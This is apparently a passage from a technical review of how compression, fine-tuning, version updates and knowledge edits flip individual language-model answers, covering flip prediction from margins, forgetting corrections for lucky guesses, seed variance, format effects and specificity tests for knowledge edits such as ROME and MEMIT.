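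KL divergence is harder to convert into flips because it grows with the square of a small perturbation. If the perturbation doubles, the margins move twice as far, but KL divergence roughly quadruples. A compression method that halves KL divergence will therefore remove only about 30% of the flips. The conversion also varies up to fourfold with the model and the text. Felicio compared pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. When the two copies came from different models and texts, the copy with more flips had the lower KL divergence in 10.8% of pairs and the lower total variation in 1.3%. When they came from the same model and text, the copy with more flips had the lower KL divergence in only 0.2% of pairs.

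Neither KL divergence nor flip rate measures how much a change harms a model. Felicio pruned one Gemma model in two ways that gave the same KL divergence and nearly the same flip rate on GSM8K. One method lowered its accuracy by 33.3 points, and the other raised it by 4.8 points.

### Compression as random noise

Shewale and colleagues use the margin to calculate how likely an answer is to flip. Let m be the difference between a reward model's scores for two answers. They assume that compression changes it to m + ε, where ε is a random error that averages zero, follows the normal distribution and has standard deviation σ. The comparison flips when the error carries the difference past zero, so

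P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An exact tie flips half the time. A comparison with a margin of one σ flips 16% of the time, and one with a margin of two σ about 2% of the time. They estimated σ from the scores before and after compression, without looking at which comparisons flipped.

In each of the 30 combinations of reward model and method used to test the formula, between 88.9% and 100% of the flips had margins smaller than two σ. This helps explain why small models are fragile. Under one method, 24.9% of the comparisons made by a model with 0.6 billion parameters had margins that small, compared with 7.0% for a model with 8 billion. The formula overestimated the flip rate in all 30 cases, typically by 20% to 45%, so the assumption of normally distributed noise is only approximate.

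*Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) finds the same behavior in two language models that fill in several words at once. When the top two candidates for a position were less than 0.1 apart, compression changed the choice 47% of the time in one model and 51% in the other.

The formula works less well for language models used as judges, which read two answers and name the better one. It predicted too few flips in two of six tests. For Qwen2.5-3B under 4-bit rounding, it predicted a flip rate of 23.6%, but the actual rate was 37.6%. Some verdicts flipped despite margins of three to five σ, where flips would be very rare under a normal distribution.

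The errors are also less random than the word "noise" suggests. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how closely two compression methods' errors matched across texts, and found an average correlation of 0.82 over 50 pairs of methods. Some inputs are therefore hard for nearly every method, but the formula uses the same σ for every input.

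In practice, counting flips on a sample often predicts the flip rate better than calculating it with the formula. Shewale and colleagues used a sample of 200 problems to predict the flip rate on the rest of the same test. The count was off by about one percentage point on average, and the formula by 2.35. On a different test, the formula predicted flips better than the count did, because it accounts for how many close decisions the new test contains. A simpler curve based on the margin did about as well as the formula on that test.

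### Whether compression shrinks margins

A competing explanation is that compression systematically shrinks margins. Khan and Tiwari attribute it to Wu and colleagues, who studied 16 language models and proposed that a margin of m becomes roughly c × m + b, with c usually below 1. Shrinking a margin can't flip an answer by itself, since 80% of a positive margin is still positive. Something else, such as the offset b or random noise, has to push the margin past zero. Smaller margins make that easier, so both explanations could be partly right.

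*HiFA4* (2026) supports the shrinkage account. It compares a model with two versions of it that do part of their calculations in 4 bits. Under the simpler 4-bit method, margins were noticeably smaller even on questions that all three versions answered correctly.

Other results count against it. In their small model, Khan and Tiwari found that rounding left c between 0.95 and 1.01. The margins instead fell by a roughly constant amount and became noisier, and the drop was larger with fewer bits. Across close decisions in many compressed models, Felicio found that compression reduced the margin in 50.4% of cases, about as often as it increased it. Felicio's result is weaker evidence than it seems, because shrinking a margin that is already close to zero barely changes it.

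Shewale and colleagues tested the two accounts against each other. One of their methods clearly shrank margins. But adding shrinkage and an offset to the noise formula improved its predictions of flips on new comparisons in only 17 of 30 cases. Shrinkage therefore seems to happen under some methods, but allowing for it has so far added little to predictions based on the original margin.

### Predicting which answers will break

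If small margins cause flips, the original model's margins should predict which answers flip, and for compression they mostly do. These predictions are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped answer ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Ranking by margin scored 0.93 for the reward models and 0.91 for Khan and Tiwari's model under 4-bit rounding.

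Confident answers can also flip, though rarely. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, one model gave its top option a probability below 70% on 16.3% of the questions, and those questions accounted for 86% of the flips under one 4-bit method. But the same method flipped 11 of the 18,125 answers that the model had given with at least 90% confidence, and 28 of 19,233 on a larger model. A team that rechecks only the uncertain answers will miss these flips.

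Version updates are much harder to predict because training can change what a model has learned, not just disturb its close decisions. Sheng and Lu studied five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, and treated the larger jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3 separately. They used two benchmarks each for multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Among the answers that the old model got right, they tested whether low confidence in the old model predicted a break:

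| Benchmark | AUROC across the five updates |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 0.74–0.84 |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | 0.65–0.75 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.54–0.68 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 0.55–0.70 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.44–0.64 |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.48–0.70 |

Low confidence helped predict which answers would break on multiple-choice questions, but on programming tasks it was sometimes worse than guessing. For the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3, this prediction scored 0.30 on MMLU-Pro, meaning that Llama 2's more confident answers were more likely to break.

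They also tried signals that use the new model, including its confidence, the distance between the two models' probabilities and how much their internal activations differed. The new model's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and the easier mathematics test. Measures of how far the update had shifted the probabilities of the generated text helped most often on harder mathematics and programming, but not for every update. The programming results are uncertain because each update broke only 10 to 17 HumanEval answers and 17 to 40 MBPP answers. Sheng and Lu suggest that confidence works better on multiple-choice questions because the answer depends on a single choice, whereas an error anywhere in a program can make it fail.

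In practice, nobody knows in advance which of the old model's answers were right. When Sheng and Lu included all the questions, the AUROC of the new model's confidence on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63. The new model's confidence is also low on questions that both models get wrong, so low confidence no longer singles out breaks.

They then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. For one update, choosing those questions by the new model's confidence would have repaired 40% of the breaks on GSM8K. But going back to the old model also undoes fixes, and only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear net gain of 1.8 points.

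### What a skew toward breaks can and can't show

A weak perturbation unrelated to whether an answer is right produces roughly equal numbers of breaks and fixes. A marked excess of breaks suggests that the intervention systematically pushed answers toward being wrong, but it can also come from undirected noise if the original model was right most of the time.

When the smallest reward model was rounded to 4 bits, among decisions with margins under two σ, 30.7% of the wrong ones flipped but only 16.1% of the right ones did. Breaks still outnumbered fixes because most of these close decisions had been right before rounding. Noise alone can therefore produce a split that is far from equal, so the fair comparison is with the split expected from noise at the model's starting accuracy.

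By that standard, the 1,000-question example looks better than the raw counts of 40 breaks and 60 fixes. The intervention broke 5.7% of the right answers. Dutta and colleagues found that wrong answers changed at most 4.9 times as often as right ones. At that ratio, undirected noise that broke the same share of right answers would change about 84 of the 300 wrong ones. If 40% of those became right, there would be about 33 fixes. There were actually 60, which suggests that the intervention corrected some answers for a reason other than chance.

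A more direct test for directed change is to perturb the model randomly by the same amount. Kaya (2026) did this with small chat models in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, and measured whether they complied with requests designed to get around their safety training. Compressing Llama-3.2-3B to 4 bits lowered its compliance from 45.0% to 34.8% of 400 requests. It stopped complying with 54 requests and started complying with 13 others.

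Kaya then replaced the rounding errors with shuffled or random errors of the same size, which hardly changed compliance on average. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the effect, and scaling them up or down changed it roughly in proportion. The skew therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding errors. The compressed model also refused more harmless requests that were written like attacks, so the skew was not simply an improvement in safety.

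Individual random perturbations still raised or lowered compliance by up to several points, although their average effect was close to zero. Because a single random perturbation can produce a skew, judging whether an intervention's skew is unusual requires comparing it with several random perturbations of the same size.

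## Fine-tuning and version updates: counting what was forgotten

Fine-tuning, unlike compression, is supposed to change some answers. The breaks that researchers call "forgetting" can have several causes. The model may have lost a fact, its first answer may have been correct by chance, or it may still give the right answer but in a format the grading program can't parse.

### Breaks and fixes at each stage of training

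Developers build a chat model in stages. They start with a base model, which has only learned to continue text. They may train it on more text from one field, such as computer code, then teach it to follow instructions, and then train it to reason step by step before answering. Harmon and colleagues compared about 30 models with the versions they started from, question by question, on 12 public benchmarks. These are the shares of all questions that each model forgot and gained, after a correction for lucky guesses:

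| Training stage | Models | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on code | Qwen2.5 Coder, four sizes | 6.4–8.0% | 4.2–6.2% |
| More pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5 Math | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | Nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models | 6.7–13.0% | 7.4–11.4% |
| Reasoning training of a base model | QwQ and three DeepSeek-R1 distillations | 5.4–9.3% | 10.0–15.4% |
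| The same, for mathematics only | Qwen2.5 Math Instruct | 21.4% | 6.7% |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | Five models | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
| The same, with much more data | Seven models | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% |

Gains and losses often nearly cancel out. Instruction tuning made the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model forget 8.0% and gain 8.9%, so its average score rose by less than one point.

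The losses and gains also vary by subject. During instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 forgot 7.3% of the mathematics questions and gained 19.3%, but in the "culture" category it forgot 25.3% and gained 3.9%. That category has only two tests, one on sports and one on film recommendations, so it is weak evidence about culture in general.

The last row has the widest range. OpenMath2, trained on a large set of mathematics problems, forgot 28.8% of the questions, more than half of those its predecessor had answered correctly. Of two other models trained from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the one trained only on code forgot 17.7% and the one trained on a mixture of subjects forgot 8.4%. In a later version of the study, Harmon and colleagues conclude that the breadth of the training data matters more than the training method.

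Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded for good answers of its own. *Retaining by Doing* (2026), however, compared the two methods on Llama and Qwen models and found that reinforcement learning consistently caused less forgetting while teaching the target task as well or better. Its evidence on this point is stronger because the study was designed to compare the methods, whereas Harmon and colleagues grouped finished models that also differed in their starting points and training data.

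Some of the gains in the table may come from the way the questions were asked. Harmon and colleagues showed base models a few worked examples before each question, but gave the instruction-tuned models only instructions. On MMLU, the base models also had to answer immediately, while the tuned models could reason first. The differences in scores therefore reflect the change in prompts as well as the training.

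### Subtracting lucky guesses

A model that answers four-option questions at random will get about a quarter of them right. If it answers at random again after training, some of those lucky answers will become wrong, and a simple count of forgotten answers will include them.

Harmon and colleagues estimate how many breaks arise this way. They make two assumptions:

- When the model doesn't know an answer, it guesses with equal probability among all k options.
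- Its guesses before and after training are independent.

Under the first assumption, one guess in k is right and the other k − 1 are wrong, so there is one lucky guess for every k − 1 wrong answers. The share of questions that the model gets right by luck is therefore

lucky guesses = (1 − accuracy) / (k − 1)

A chance break needs a lucky guess before training and a wrong answer after it. Harmon and colleagues multiply the two shares:

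chance breaks = ((1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1)) × (1 − accuracy after)

The correction subtracts the estimated share of chance breaks from the observed share of breaks, and counts any negative result as zero. The estimated share of chance fixes is the same, so the correction normally leaves the difference between fixes and breaks unchanged.

The formula removes too little. For example, suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions, knowing 600 of the answers and guessing the other 400. After training, it knows the same 600 and guesses the other 400 again, so it gets 600 + 100 = 700 right both times. Each guessed question has a 1/4 chance of being right before training and a 3/4 chance of being wrong after, so about 400 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 75 questions will go from right to wrong. The formula gives (0.30 / 3) × 0.30 = 3%, or 30 questions, so the other 45 would count as forgotten even though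 the model still knows all 600 answers.

The formula is wrong because it multiplies by the overall share of wrong answers, which gives the 100 lucky guesses the same 30% chance of being wrong the second time as any other question. But an unknown question stays unknown, so the true chance is 75%. The formula would be right only if the 400 unknown questions were chosen at random again each time. About 160 questions would then be unknown both times, and about 160 × 3/16 = 30 of them would be guessed right the first time and wrong the second.

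When the model's knowledge doesn't change, the formula removes a fraction of chance breaks equal to the fraction of questions the model doesn't know. That is 40% in the test case, 100% for a model that knows nothing, and only about 13% for a model with 90% accuracy on four-option questions.

Repeated guesses cause the opposite error. A model that always picks the same option when it doesn't know the answer will produce no chance breaks, but the formula will still subtract 30 and so understate any real forgetting. In the test case, the formula gives the right number only if the model repeats 60% of its guesses and makes the other 40% afresh.

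Guesses aren't always spread evenly across the options either. If the model can rule out two of the four options on each of the 400 questions, it will guess half of them correctly and reach 80% accuracy. About 100 questions will then break by chance, and the formula removes about 13 of them.

These errors could matter for the published results. By the study's estimate, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model knew about 70% of the answers both before and after instruction tuning. If it guessed afresh among four options on the remaining 30%, about 5.6% of all questions would go from right to wrong by chance, and the formula would remove about 1.7 points. Up to four of the eight points of reported forgetting could then come from guessing that the formula didn't remove. The true amount depends on how often the model repeated its guesses and on the number of options, which varies between the benchmarks.

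The study's worked example also contains an arithmetic error. If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, the study gives raw forgetting as 10% and corrected forgetting as "only about 6%". The formula subtracts (0.20 / 3) × 0.30 = 2%, so corrected forgetting should be 8%. The version published at the ICLR conference in 2026 repeats the 6% figure.

The true amount forgotten is larger still, because the formula leaves out forgotten answers that the model guesses correctly. If a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options, it knows 73.3% of the answers at 80% accuracy and 60% at 70% accuracy. It must therefore have forgotten at least 13.3% of all the answers, more than the 10-point fall in accuracy.

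### Better estimates from the same answers

The number of questions that the model got wrong both times gives a better estimate of chance breaks. If guesses are independent and evenly spread, a four-option question guessed twice is wrong both times with probability 9/16 and breaks with probability 3/16, so there should be one chance break for every three questions that stay wrong. In the test case, 225 questions stay wrong, which gives the correct figure of 75 chance breaks. For questions with k options, the estimate is the number that stay wrong divided by k − 1.

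This estimate can also show that the assumption of independent guessing is false. In this reference's 1,000-question example, 240 questions stayed wrong. If they had four options each, independent guessing would produce about 80 breaks, but there were only 40, so the model must have repeated many of its guesses.

Counting changes from one wrong answer to another allows for this repetition. A model that guesses afresh among four options moves from one wrong answer to a different wrong one twice as often as from the right answer to a wrong one. Half the number of wrong-to-wrong changes therefore estimates the number of chance breaks, however many other guesses the model repeats. The example had 25 such changes, so about 12 or 13 of its 40 breaks would be due to guessing, compared with 28 under the formula of Harmon and colleagues. The wrong-to-wrong estimate still assumes that fresh guesses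 are spread evenly across the options, and it becomes unreliable when there are few such changes.

Asking each question several times avoids most of these assumptions. Harmon and colleagues checked their results by counting a question as forgotten only if two runs of the old model were right and two runs of the new one were wrong. In the test case, this rule would count about 14 false breaks instead of 75. The study's results under this rule correlated closely with those from the formula, which supports its broad comparisons between training stages. But the correlation doesn't confirm the percentages, because two measures can rank models in the same order even if one is consistently too high.

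### Breaks between model generations

A version update can break answers even when developers repeat the same fine-tuning. Many companies adapt a general model to their own task by training a small add-on, called an adapter, which they have to train again when a new version of the model appears. In MUSCLE (2024), Echterhoff and colleagues used the same training procedure on the old and new versions, and some answers that had been right became wrong. The models they tested are now several generations old.

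They then trained an additional adapter to make the updated model more compatible with its predecessor. It reduced breaks by up to 40%, for example in the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. Xu and Wu still found the problem in repeated tests of the newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

### What learning to program did to mathematics

Fine-tuning can also include safeguards against breaks from the start. In *Learn Here, Move Less Elsewhere*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained models on 120 short programming problems and then checked their answers to the GSM8K mathematics problems. Their method, ATLAS, first records the model's typical activation patterns as it reads mathematics. It then trains a small added component to improve the model's programming, and filters that component so it acts less along the directions in which the mathematical activations usually vary.

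The researchers compared ATLAS with three alternatives. One trained a similar component without the filter, one mixed mathematics examples into the training, and one penalized changes in the model's probabilities on mathematics text. A model that learns less usually changes less too, so they compared versions that solved the same number of programming problems.

Before training, Qwen3.5-9B answered 896 of the mathematics problems correctly and 423 incorrectly. The averages over nine comparisons, three for each alternative, were:

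| | Breaks | Fixes | Wrong to different wrong | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | 82 | 123 | 91 | +3.1 points |
| ATLAS | 33 | 50 | 52 | +1.3 points |

ATLAS reduced breaks and fixes by 60% each. Because the alternatives fixed more answers than they broke, they ended with higher accuracy. ATLAS is the better choice here only if a break does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a fix does good.

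The balance of broken and fixed answers was different for another model, GLM-4-9B. Over three training runs, the unfiltered component broke 651 answers and fixed 295, which lowered average accuracy by nine points. Mixing in mathematics examples broke 313 and fixed 632, which raised average accuracy by eight points. ATLAS broke 183 and fixed 121. A fine-tuning method's effect on one model is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another.

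### Why one trained model isn't enough

Training involves random choices, such as the starting values of new parameters. A number called the seed determines these choices, so changing the seed produces a different model, as it did with Bhojanapalli and colleagues' image classifiers.

Lin and colleagues trained with three seeds. For the alternatives to ATLAS on Qwen3.5-9B, these are the breaks in each trained model, with the number of passes through the training data in brackets:

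| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 91 (2) | 113 (3) | 59 (1) |
| Mathematics examples mixed in | 71 (1) | 65 (1) | 117 (3) |
| Penalty for changed probabilities | 73 (1) | 96 (4) | 55 (1) |

Mixing in mathematics examples would seem to prevent more than 40% of the breaks if we had only the second seed, but to double them if we had only the third.

Much of this variation comes from training length. The five models trained for one pass broke 55 to 73 answers, and the four trained for longer broke 91 to 117. Training lengths differed because Lin and colleagues chose versions with matching programming scores, which the models reached after different numbers of passes. Comparisons of fine-tuning methods therefore need to report training length as well as seed. The advantage of ATLAS doesn't depend on training length, because it broke only 30 to 37 answers in every comparison,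 including those where it had trained for longer.

ATLAS's advantage is less certain over LoRA-Null and OPLoRA, which also restrict the directions that training can change. On Qwen3-8B, ATLAS changed 8% fewer mathematics answers than they did, but the result varied by seed. It changed 13% fewer with one seed, 20% fewer with another and 13% more with a third.

Lin and colleagues give a 95% interval for the overall result, from 7% more changes to 22% fewer. They calculated it by repeatedly resampling the questions while keeping the trained models fixed, so it shows how much the result might vary with other questions, but not how much it might vary if the models were trained again. A rough interval based on the differences between the three seeds would run from about 37% more changes to 51% fewer. Adding thousands of questions would not narrow this second interval much, because there would still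 be only three seeds.

The study by Harmon and colleagues has the same limitation. It reports a margin of error for each model, but that margin comes from asking the same trained model again. Nearly all the models are single releases, so a high rate of forgetting could be due to the method, the data or one unlucky training run.

How many seeds a team needs depends on its question. A company deciding whether to release a model it has trained should test that model thoroughly, because its users will only use that one. Showing that a method tends to break fewer answers requires training several models with each method and listing the breaks and fixes for every seed. It also helps to check whether the same questions break each time, because a question that breaks under every seed suggests a regular effect of the training, while one that breaks under a single seed may be due to chance.

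### Lost knowledge or a changed way of answering

Training can change how a model writes its answers without changing its knowledge. Lin and colleagues showed this by grading Qwen3-8B in two ways on 1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They first took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability. They also let the model write up to two tokens and looked for a letter from A to E.

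| | Most probable option correct | Written answer correct | No usable letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.5% | 65.1% | 24.5% |
| After ATLAS | 85.2% | 68.2% | 21.1% |
| After the other methods | 85.2% | 74.7% | 13.0% |

After the model learned to program with the other methods, its written answers to everyday knowledge questions scored almost ten points higher. But its preferred option changed on only 1.4% of the questions, and its preferences became very slightly less accurate. Most of the improvement therefore came from the model getting better at answering with the letter of an option. The gains in mathematics might have a similar cause, since they too came from training on only 120 programming problems.

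Format changes can also look like forgetting. When Harmon and colleagues tested code-trained models with no worked examples in the prompt, the models seemed to have forgotten a great deal. Many had responded with a program that contained the answer. Much of the apparent forgetting disappeared when the prompt included examples. Another code model gave a number when it was supposed to give the letter beside it. Qwen2.5 Math Instruct, which had one of the highest rates of forgetting, sometimes produced random text in several languages.

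Average scores for knowledge can miss these changes. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) separates what a model can do under ideal prompting, what it does by default and how reliably it follows a required format. Training an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal material raised its score on a difficult knowledge test by 0.4% and its score for following instructions by 0.7%, but lowered its performance across languages by 16.4%. These are changes in average scores, so the number of individual breaks may be larger.

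Different tests can separate the possible causes of a break:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The grader misread the answer | Read a sample of the answers, or use a better extraction program | The text contains the right answer |
| The model no longer follows the format | Count unusable answers separately, and compare the probabilities of the options | The right option is still the most probable |
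| The prompt no longer draws out the answer | Ask again with worked examples or different wording | The model answers correctly far more often than by guessing |
| The model has lost the knowledge | Try all of these | The model does no better than guessing |

The team must apply any new grading rule to all the answers from both models, because regrading the breaks alone can only reduce their number and make the intervention look better than it was. Harmon and colleagues used a second language model to extract the answers, which reduced the apparent forgetting of Qwen2.5 Math Instruct but left the general trends the same. They also showed the extracting model the correct answer, so its results are worth checking by hand in case it was too generous.

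Retesting also needs a comparison. If a model has forgotten 40 answers to four-option questions, it will still get about ten right by guessing. That number will be higher if the team allows repeated attempts and counts a single correct one as recovery. The recovered share means little unless it clearly exceeds what guessing would produce. Testing the original model with the new wording will also show whether that wording makes the questions easier.

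A model that fails every test may still contain the information in a form that none of the prompts drew out. The tests can therefore show that knowledge survives but not that it is gone. Harmon and colleagues warn that their measure of forgetting may partly reflect a failure to draw out what the model knows.

A better prompt or a more flexible grader may fix a format problem, while lost knowledge may require more training or a return to the old model. Until then, a program that expects a single letter will fail whether the model has lost the format or the knowledge, so a team should keep the original count of breaks and report the recovered answers beside it.

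## Knowledge edits: testing nearby facts, implied facts and general ability

Unlike fine-tuning, which is meant to change many of a model's answers, a knowledge edit is meant to change a single fact. Nearly every other answer should stay the same, but it is hard to choose which ones to check for damage. An edit about one physicist can wrongly change answers about other physicists, and it can also require new answers to questions about the physicist's family. A long series of edits can leave a model unable to answer anything.

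### One edit and three scores

Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). They treat one matrix of parameters, W, in a middle layer of the model as a table for looking up facts. When the model reads a name such as Pierre Curie, the matrix receives a list of numbers k that represents the person and outputs a list v that carries facts about him. ROME computes k from several short texts that end in the name, and then searches for a new v that makes the model predict the desired answer. Finally, it changes the matrix so that

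new W × k = new v

while disturbing the outputs for other subjects as little as possible.

One of their edits inserts the false statement that Pierre Curie, a physicist, worked in medicine. Researchers often test with false facts because the model can't have learned them in training. Three scores then measure the result:

| Score | Example prompt | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Edit success | Pierre Curie's area of work is | "Medicine" is more probable than "physics" |
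| Generalization | Pierre Curie's expertise is in the field of | "Medicine" is more probable than "physics" |
| Specificity | Robert A. Millikan's area of work is | "Physics" is more probable than "medicine" |

Each score is the share of prompts that give the desired result. The third prompt is about Millikan, who was also a physicist. Meng and colleagues call this a neighborhood prompt, meaning a prompt about another subject that shares the old answer. Their test set, CounterFact, contains 21,919 false facts, each with two rewordings and ten neighborhood prompts.

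Random unrelated facts reveal little damage, so the test uses neighboring facts instead. On zsRE, an older test set, GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of unrelated questions correctly before editing and 23.2% after ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact. On neighborhood prompts, the same kind of fine-tuning cut specificity from 78.1% to 40.4%.

An edit can pass the first test and fail either of the others, as the results for the larger model GPT-J show:

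| Method | Edit success | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each parameter's change | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Unlimited fine-tuning made the model prefer the new answer for almost every neighbor too. Limited fine-tuning taught the model the new answer to the original prompt, but the model often reverted to the old one when the wording changed.

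Some of the damage doesn't count as a break because the model was already wrong. GPT-2 XL described Millikan as an astronomer before the edit, and as a medical scientist after edits with two other methods.

### What the specificity score compares

The neighborhood test has a blind spot, because it asks about Millikan without mentioning Curie. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, edited a model to place the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre, the model also completed a sentence about Obama's birthplace with "Rome". They therefore built a stricter test, CounterFact+, which puts the edited statement before each neighborhood prompt. In the Curie example, the prompt would become "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine. Robert A. Millikan's area of work is". The specificity of GPT-J fell sharply:

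| Method | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 63% |
| Limited fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |

MEMIT extends ROME by spreading the change over several layers, which lets it insert thousands of facts at once. The sentence added in the stricter test lowered even the unedited model's score, to 63%, so ROME's score on that test should be compared with 63%. ROME scored 4 points below the unedited model on the original test and 30 points below it on the stricter one.

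Comparing only two candidate answers creates another blind spot. If an edit makes the model call Millikan a chemist, "physics" may still be more probable than "medicine", and the test will record no damage. Researchers have several alternatives:

| What the score compares | When an answer passes | What the score can miss or mislabel |
|---|---|---|
| Two candidates | The old fact is more probable than the inserted one | A switch to any third answer |
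| A reference answer | The model gives the answer in the data set | Correct answers in other words, and errors from before the edit |
| The top answer before and after | The most probable answer is the same | Shifts too small to change the top answer |
| All probabilities before and after | No pass mark; a KL divergence of zero means no change | Whether a change is harmful |

Papers from 2026 still use "specificity" for different comparisons. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) compares two candidate answers on CounterFact, while *MetaKE* (2026) requires the top answer on zsRE to stay the same.

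The choice can hide a great deal of change. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, used MEMIT to insert 2,000 CounterFact facts into Llama 3 8B. MEMIT has a setting that controls how strongly it protects other knowledge, and they varied it:

| Protection of other knowledge | Two-candidate specificity | First token unchanged | KL divergence |
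|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 89.3% | 100% | 0 |
| Strong | 89.7% | 95.4% | 0.015 |
| Standard | 87.7% | 76.8% | 0.431 |
| Weak | 87.1% | 74.1% | 0.552 |

At the standard setting, the model's most probable first token changed on almost a quarter of the unrelated prompts, but the two-candidate score fell by only 1.6 points. Some of the token changes may be harmless, since a model can begin the same correct answer with a different word.

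Scoring specificity against reference answers caused worse problems. On zsRE, the unedited model's own answer agreed with the reference on only about a third of the questions. An editing method called AdaEdit raised the specificity score from 38.6% to 48.0%, although only 13.8% of the first tokens stayed the same. The 2,000 short answers may have taught the model to use the short form that the grader expected, much as training on programming did for multiple-choice answers in the work of Lin and colleagues. Whatever the cause, a specificity score that rises after editing can't measure how little the model changed.

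### When other answers ought to change

Some answers should change along with the edited fact. If an edit changes Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model should also say that Marie Curie's husband worked in medicine. Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, called these consequences ripple effects and built a test set for them, RippleEdits. They found that prominent editing methods often failed to update the related facts. RippleEdits covers single edits and only a small fraction of their possible consequences.

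An edit can fail to carry over even to a reversed version of the same sentence. Meng and colleagues note that ROME stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle," so changing both takes two edits.

Ripple effects make a raw count of breaks misleading. Suppose the intervention in the 1,000-question example was an edit, and that it changes the correct answer to 20 questions that the model used to get right. The edited model gives the new answer to 12 of them and the old answer to the other eight. An answer key written before the edit marks the 12 proper updates as breaks and the eight failures as correct. Revising the key and applying it to both models gives a different table:

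| | Old key | Revised key |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks | 40 | 28 |
| Fixes | 60 | 72 |
| Right both times | 660 | 652 |
| Wrong both times | 240 | 248 |
| Change in accuracy | +2.0 points | +4.4 points |

Reporting the two kinds of question separately is clearer still. The edit updated 12 of the 20 implied answers. On the other 980 questions, it broke 28 answers and fixed 60. The break rate among previously correct items in this second group is 28 / 680, or 4.1%, instead of 5.7%.

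The team should revise the key before looking at the edited model's answers. Otherwise it will be tempted to excuse breaks as consequences of the edit and overlook answers that should have changed but didn't. False facts make the revision harder because their consequences are often unclear. If Curie had worked in medicine, would he still have shared a Nobel Prize in physics? Questions like this have no defensible answer and are best left out of the count.

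### Whether edits work in ordinary generation

Many published success scores come from teacher forcing, in which the model predicts an answer one token at a time and the test replaces each prediction with the correct token before the model predicts the next. Suppose the new answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" and the model would have begun with "Illinois". Once the test supplies "Massachusetts", the model can easily predict "Institute of Technology" and get three of the four words right, even though it would have named a different university on its own.

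Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested six editing methods on questions that three models had originally answered wrongly, making one edit at a time. Average success was about 96% under the usual test and 39% when the models answered as they would for a user. They then changed the test conditions step by step on Llama 3 8B. In this table, each row keeps the changes from the rows above it:

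| Test condition | ROME | WISE |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone, with teacher forcing | 98.5% | 90.8% |
| Instructions before the question | 93.0% | 83.8% |
| The model continues from its own words | 85.1% | 59.2% |
| Another language model judges the answer | 78.3% | 48.2% |
| The answer runs until the model stops | 55.6% | 10.8% |

WISE keeps new facts in a separate memory. For both methods, the final step, which let answers run past the length of the correct one, lowered scores more than removing teacher forcing did. The edited models often went on to repeat the answer, drift to another subject or contradict themselves. One correctly said "April 1st" when asked about April Fools' Day and then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd".

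Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, accept the criticism of teacher forcing but also distrust the language-model judge. Most of the correct answers in editing tests have fewer than five tokens, while the judge may have to read up to 512, and they argue that this mismatch biases its verdicts. Their own results with Llama 3 8B show that the choice of grader matters:

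| Method | Teacher forcing | Exact match in free generation | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 18.1% | 34.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 84.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 58.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 56.6% |

Even the unedited model scored 45.7% under teacher forcing. RLEdit beat UltraEdit by 14 points when scored by exact match, but by only about two points when scored by the judge. A simpler grader may be enough for short answers, since *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) found that exact string matching rarely rejected correct ones.

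Gu and colleagues also asked each edited model to choose between its old answer, the new one and "uncertain". The models chose the new answer much less often than they had produced it in the usual tests. Gu and colleagues infer that the edits had not really replaced the old knowledge. The result could also mean that the edits generalized poorly to multiple-choice questions. Either way, a user who asks a multiple-choice question may get the old answer.

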